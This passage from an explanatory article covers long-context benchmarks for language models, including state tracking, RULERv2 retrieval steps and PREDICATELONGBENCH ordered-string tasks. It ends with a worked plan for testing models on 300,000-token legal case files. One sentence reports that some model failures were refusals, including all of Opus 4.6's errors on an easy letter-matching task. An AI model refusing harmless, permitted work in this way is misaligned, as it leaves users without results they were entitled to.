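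Part of the difficulty may come from how transformers work. The paper reviews earlier proofs that, under certain assumptions about arithmetic, a transformer that stores numbers with limited precision can solve only the fixed-value problems at every length. Some recurrent networks, which update a running record as they read, can in principle solve all four kinds.

To check this, the researchers trained 275-million-parameter models on 8 to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000. Transformers learned the fixed and new values but failed on longer sequences, the best of them at about ten times the training length. The recurrent models handled the first three kinds of update perfectly at every length but generalised only partly on exchanges. However, a 7-billion-parameter model that combines the two designs, pretrained on ordinary text, scored at chance on exchanges. A model's design is therefore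 weak evidence of how it will score.

Wording affects scores too. The researchers wrote every sample in six forms, including spreadsheet instructions, descriptions of people moving between rooms, and RULER's magic numbers. Open-weight models did much better on the RULER form than on the spreadsheet form, and the paper's main chart for these models shows the best of the six results.

Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes research notes, repeated the comparison with 76 short fixed-value problems, where the model has nothing to track. Each question had five options, so random guessing would score 20%:

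| Model | RULER wording | Code | Spreadsheet instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 85% | 76% | 25% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 97% | 93% | 42% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The RULER prompts were about twice as long as the spreadsheet ones, so length can't explain the gap. The gap shrinks as the models improve, and these models are tiny, so a leading model may not show it on problems this easy. A tester should still word the questions as they would be worded in the intended job, because a model may handle "the number for silver" well and "the rent under Schedule 2" badly.

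Two unrelated projects have almost the same name. Microsoft's STATE-Bench measures whether agents improve with experience on business tasks. Parslee's StateBench tests agents' memory, and it is the one that "pip install statebench" installs.

### Separating retrieval from solving

A model that gives a wrong answer about a changing value may have missed an update, or it may have found every update and combined them badly. *RULERv2* (2025) helps distinguish these failures with tasks that become harder in steps, from simple retrieval to solving a problem. Its three families of tasks are needles with several keys, needles with several values, and questions over many documents. If a model's score drops at one step, the tester knows which skill to examine.

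The researchers tested seven closed and 24 open-weight models, and all of them got worse as the input grew. Models did better when the researchers had them retrieve the relevant text first and then solve the problem with it, instead of asking them to do both at once. Models that could reason before answering often split the task this way on their own. Even the best open-weight models had trouble with basic retrieval and copying, which lowered their scores on the harder tasks.

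A tester can build the same steps from any document. For a contract, the first question could ask the model to copy clause 14.2 exactly, the second to find the clause about late delivery, and the third to calculate the penalty for a delivery nine days late. If a model fails only the third, the problem is probably the calculation, which more retrieval software won't fix.

NVIDIA publishes example scores:

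| Model | 8,192 tokens | 131,072 | 262,144 | 1 million | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 94.3 | 89.0 | – | – | 91.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 91.3 | 85.5 | 82.5 | 77.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.2 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 75.2 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 92.9 | 75.7 | – | – | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, standard version | 87.3 | 78.2 | 65.3 | 36.1 | 83.7 |

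The averages in the last column match the means over the five lengths up to 131,072 tokens, without the three longer ones. Over all eight lengths, the standard Qwen3 averages 71.6, and GPT-4.1 (84.5) falls just behind Gemini without reasoning (84.8). A reader choosing a model for million-token inputs should ignore the last column.

Reasoning helped Gemini at all five lengths where both settings have scores. The reasoning version of Qwen3 was 5.6 points ahead of the standard version on the shortest input but 2.5 points behind at 131,072 tokens, so reasoning doesn't reliably offset the effect of longer inputs. Newer models have replaced all of these models. The table also combines every step into one number, which hides the information the suite is designed to provide, so testers who run RULERv2 should report each step separately.

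### Questions that need the whole text

A model can answer a needle question once it has found the needle, but to answer "Which tenant paid late most often?" it has to consider every payment in the file. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, built a controlled test that moves step by step from the first kind of question to the second.

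In the synthetic version, the context is a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings, or about 128,000 tokens. The basic task is to find five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. Five random strings are in order once in 120 times, so the list would contain over 200 accidental answers. The program breaks these up and leaves only the planted one.

In one harder version, the model must find the longest ordered run without being told its length. It therefore has to remember the best run so far until the end of the list. In another, the program adds eight decoys, each an ordered run of five with two neighbouring strings swapped. These are the percentages correct with 100 examples per task, high reasoning and a limit of 16,000 output tokens:

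| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find five strings in order | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest run in order | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find five in order, eight decoys scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Find five in order, the same decoys grouped with the target | 98 | 70 | 64 |

The last two rows are the most useful for a tester. They have the same decoys and length, but their scores differ by at least 62 points, so spreading out the decoys caused most of the drop. Jain and Velingker suggest that grouped decoys form a distinctive region that the model can go to directly. A test with decoys should therefore scatter them as the real documents would. For example, six drafts of a clause are much easier to handle in one appendix than in six different letters.

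Token counts are also an incomplete measure of difficulty. With shorter strings, about 60,000 fit into the same 128,000 tokens, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%. The output limit was 128,000 tokens in both cases.

Running out of output tokens was the main cause of failure across models. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 62% on the basic task with a limit of 16,000 output tokens and 92% with 128,000. On the longest-run task, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with low reasoning (15%) than with high (2%), perhaps because it stopped in time to answer. A tester should set the limit that the real application will use. Some failures were refusals, including all of Opus 4.6's errors on an easier letter-matching task. Sorting random strings is also unlike any job a user would give a model.

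OOLONG, on which DeepSeek-V3.2 scored zero because of formatting in Wang's study, also requires a model to use almost every entry in a long text. DeepSeek-V3.2's score of 42.1% with the recursive system implies that OOLONG gives partial credit, since marking 20 answers right or wrong can only produce multiples of 5%. Partial credit helps when comparing weak models, but a lawyer counting breaches needs to know whether there were three or four.

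Testers can also make RULER's common-words task depend on more of the text by changing the word frequencies, which Hsieh and colleagues made adjustable. If each common word appears 30 times and each uncommon word appears 25 times instead of three, the last eighth of the list will contain about four of each common word and three of each uncommon one. Those counts are too close to distinguish the two groups reliably.

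### Choosing tests for a 300,000-token case file

Suppose a law firm wants a model to read case files of about 300,000 tokens. The model has to find clauses, work out the current terms of amended contracts, and count events such as late payments. Published scores can help the firm shortlist models, but none of the tests above combines this length with this kind of text. The firm should build its own test from closed files of the same type, planting facts written in the style of the documents and measuring length with each model's tokenizer.

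To test whether a model can find a clause, the program plants one in the file and asks about it in a client's words instead of the contract's. The file also contains a similar clause from another agreement elsewhere. The firm runs 20 trials at each of five depths. In 50 further trials, the file contains the similar clause but not the planted one, and the correct answer is that the requested clause is absent.

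**Following amended terms.** This test uses StateBench's second and third kinds of update, with three to eight amendments spread through the file. The program should choose figures that give each likely mistake its own wrong answer. For example:

- The contract sets a monthly fee of $10,000.
- The first amendment raises it by $500.
- The second sets it at $12,000.
- The third raises it by 5%.
- A later, unsigned letter proposes $11,000.

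The correct fee is $12,600. A model that answers $11,000 took the latest figure, which comes from the letter. One that answers $12,000 missed the 5% rise, and one that answers $11,025 missed the second amendment. The letter is based on an idea from *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, which includes later mentions that have no authority, so a model that always prefers the latest value scores badly. A firm whose cases involve repeated transfers between several owners should add exchanges.

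**Counting events.** The program plants 5 to 30 late payments, described in varied wording, among payments made on time. The model must give the total and list the dates. Only the exact total counts as correct, but the dates show whether the model missed events or invented them.

The table gives the number of trials at 300,000 tokens and a pass mark for each test. The last two columns show how often a model would pass if its true success rate were 90% or 99%:

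| Test | Trials | Pass mark | Passes at a true rate of 90% | Passes at a true rate of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause present | 100 | 97 | 1% | 98% |
| Clause missing | 50 | 48 | 11% | 99% |
| Amended terms | 100 | 95 | 6% | over 99% |
| Exact count | 50 | 45 | 62% | over 99% |

The pass mark for counting is the most lenient because one mistake can make the total wrong. A model that handles each of 20 late payments correctly 99% of the time gets the total right only 82% of the time if its errors are independent. A model whose true rate is 80% would pass this test about 5% of the time.

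The right pass marks depend on how the answers are checked. If a lawyer reads every clause the model cites, an invented clause wastes a few minutes, but a missed one may go unnoticed, so the firm should be strictest about the first test. If nobody checks the totals, a pass mark of 45 out of 50 is too low.

The firm should start with the same 300 trials at 10,000 tokens, which cost $30 at $10 per million input tokens. A model that fails there has a problem unrelated to length, and the firm can drop it or correct the prompt before paying for long inputs. Running the 300 trials at 300,000 tokens costs $900, or more if the service charges extra for long prompts.

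Tests with planted facts leave out much of what makes real case files difficult, such as handwriting that a scanner misread or documents that contradict each other. The firm should add 60 questions about its real files that its lawyers have already answered, about 20 for each of the three demands. The model should answer each question without the file, with only the relevant passages, and with the full file. The full-file runs cost another $180. A reasonable pass mark is 54 correct with the full file, which would put the true success rate between about 80% and 95%.

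If a model passes the first two tests but fails at counting, the firm could try the two-stage approach that worked in RULERv2. The model goes through the file in sections and lists each late payment with its date and page. An ordinary program then removes duplicates and counts the rest. The firm can check whether this procedure is good enough by testing it on fifty new cases with the same pass mark.
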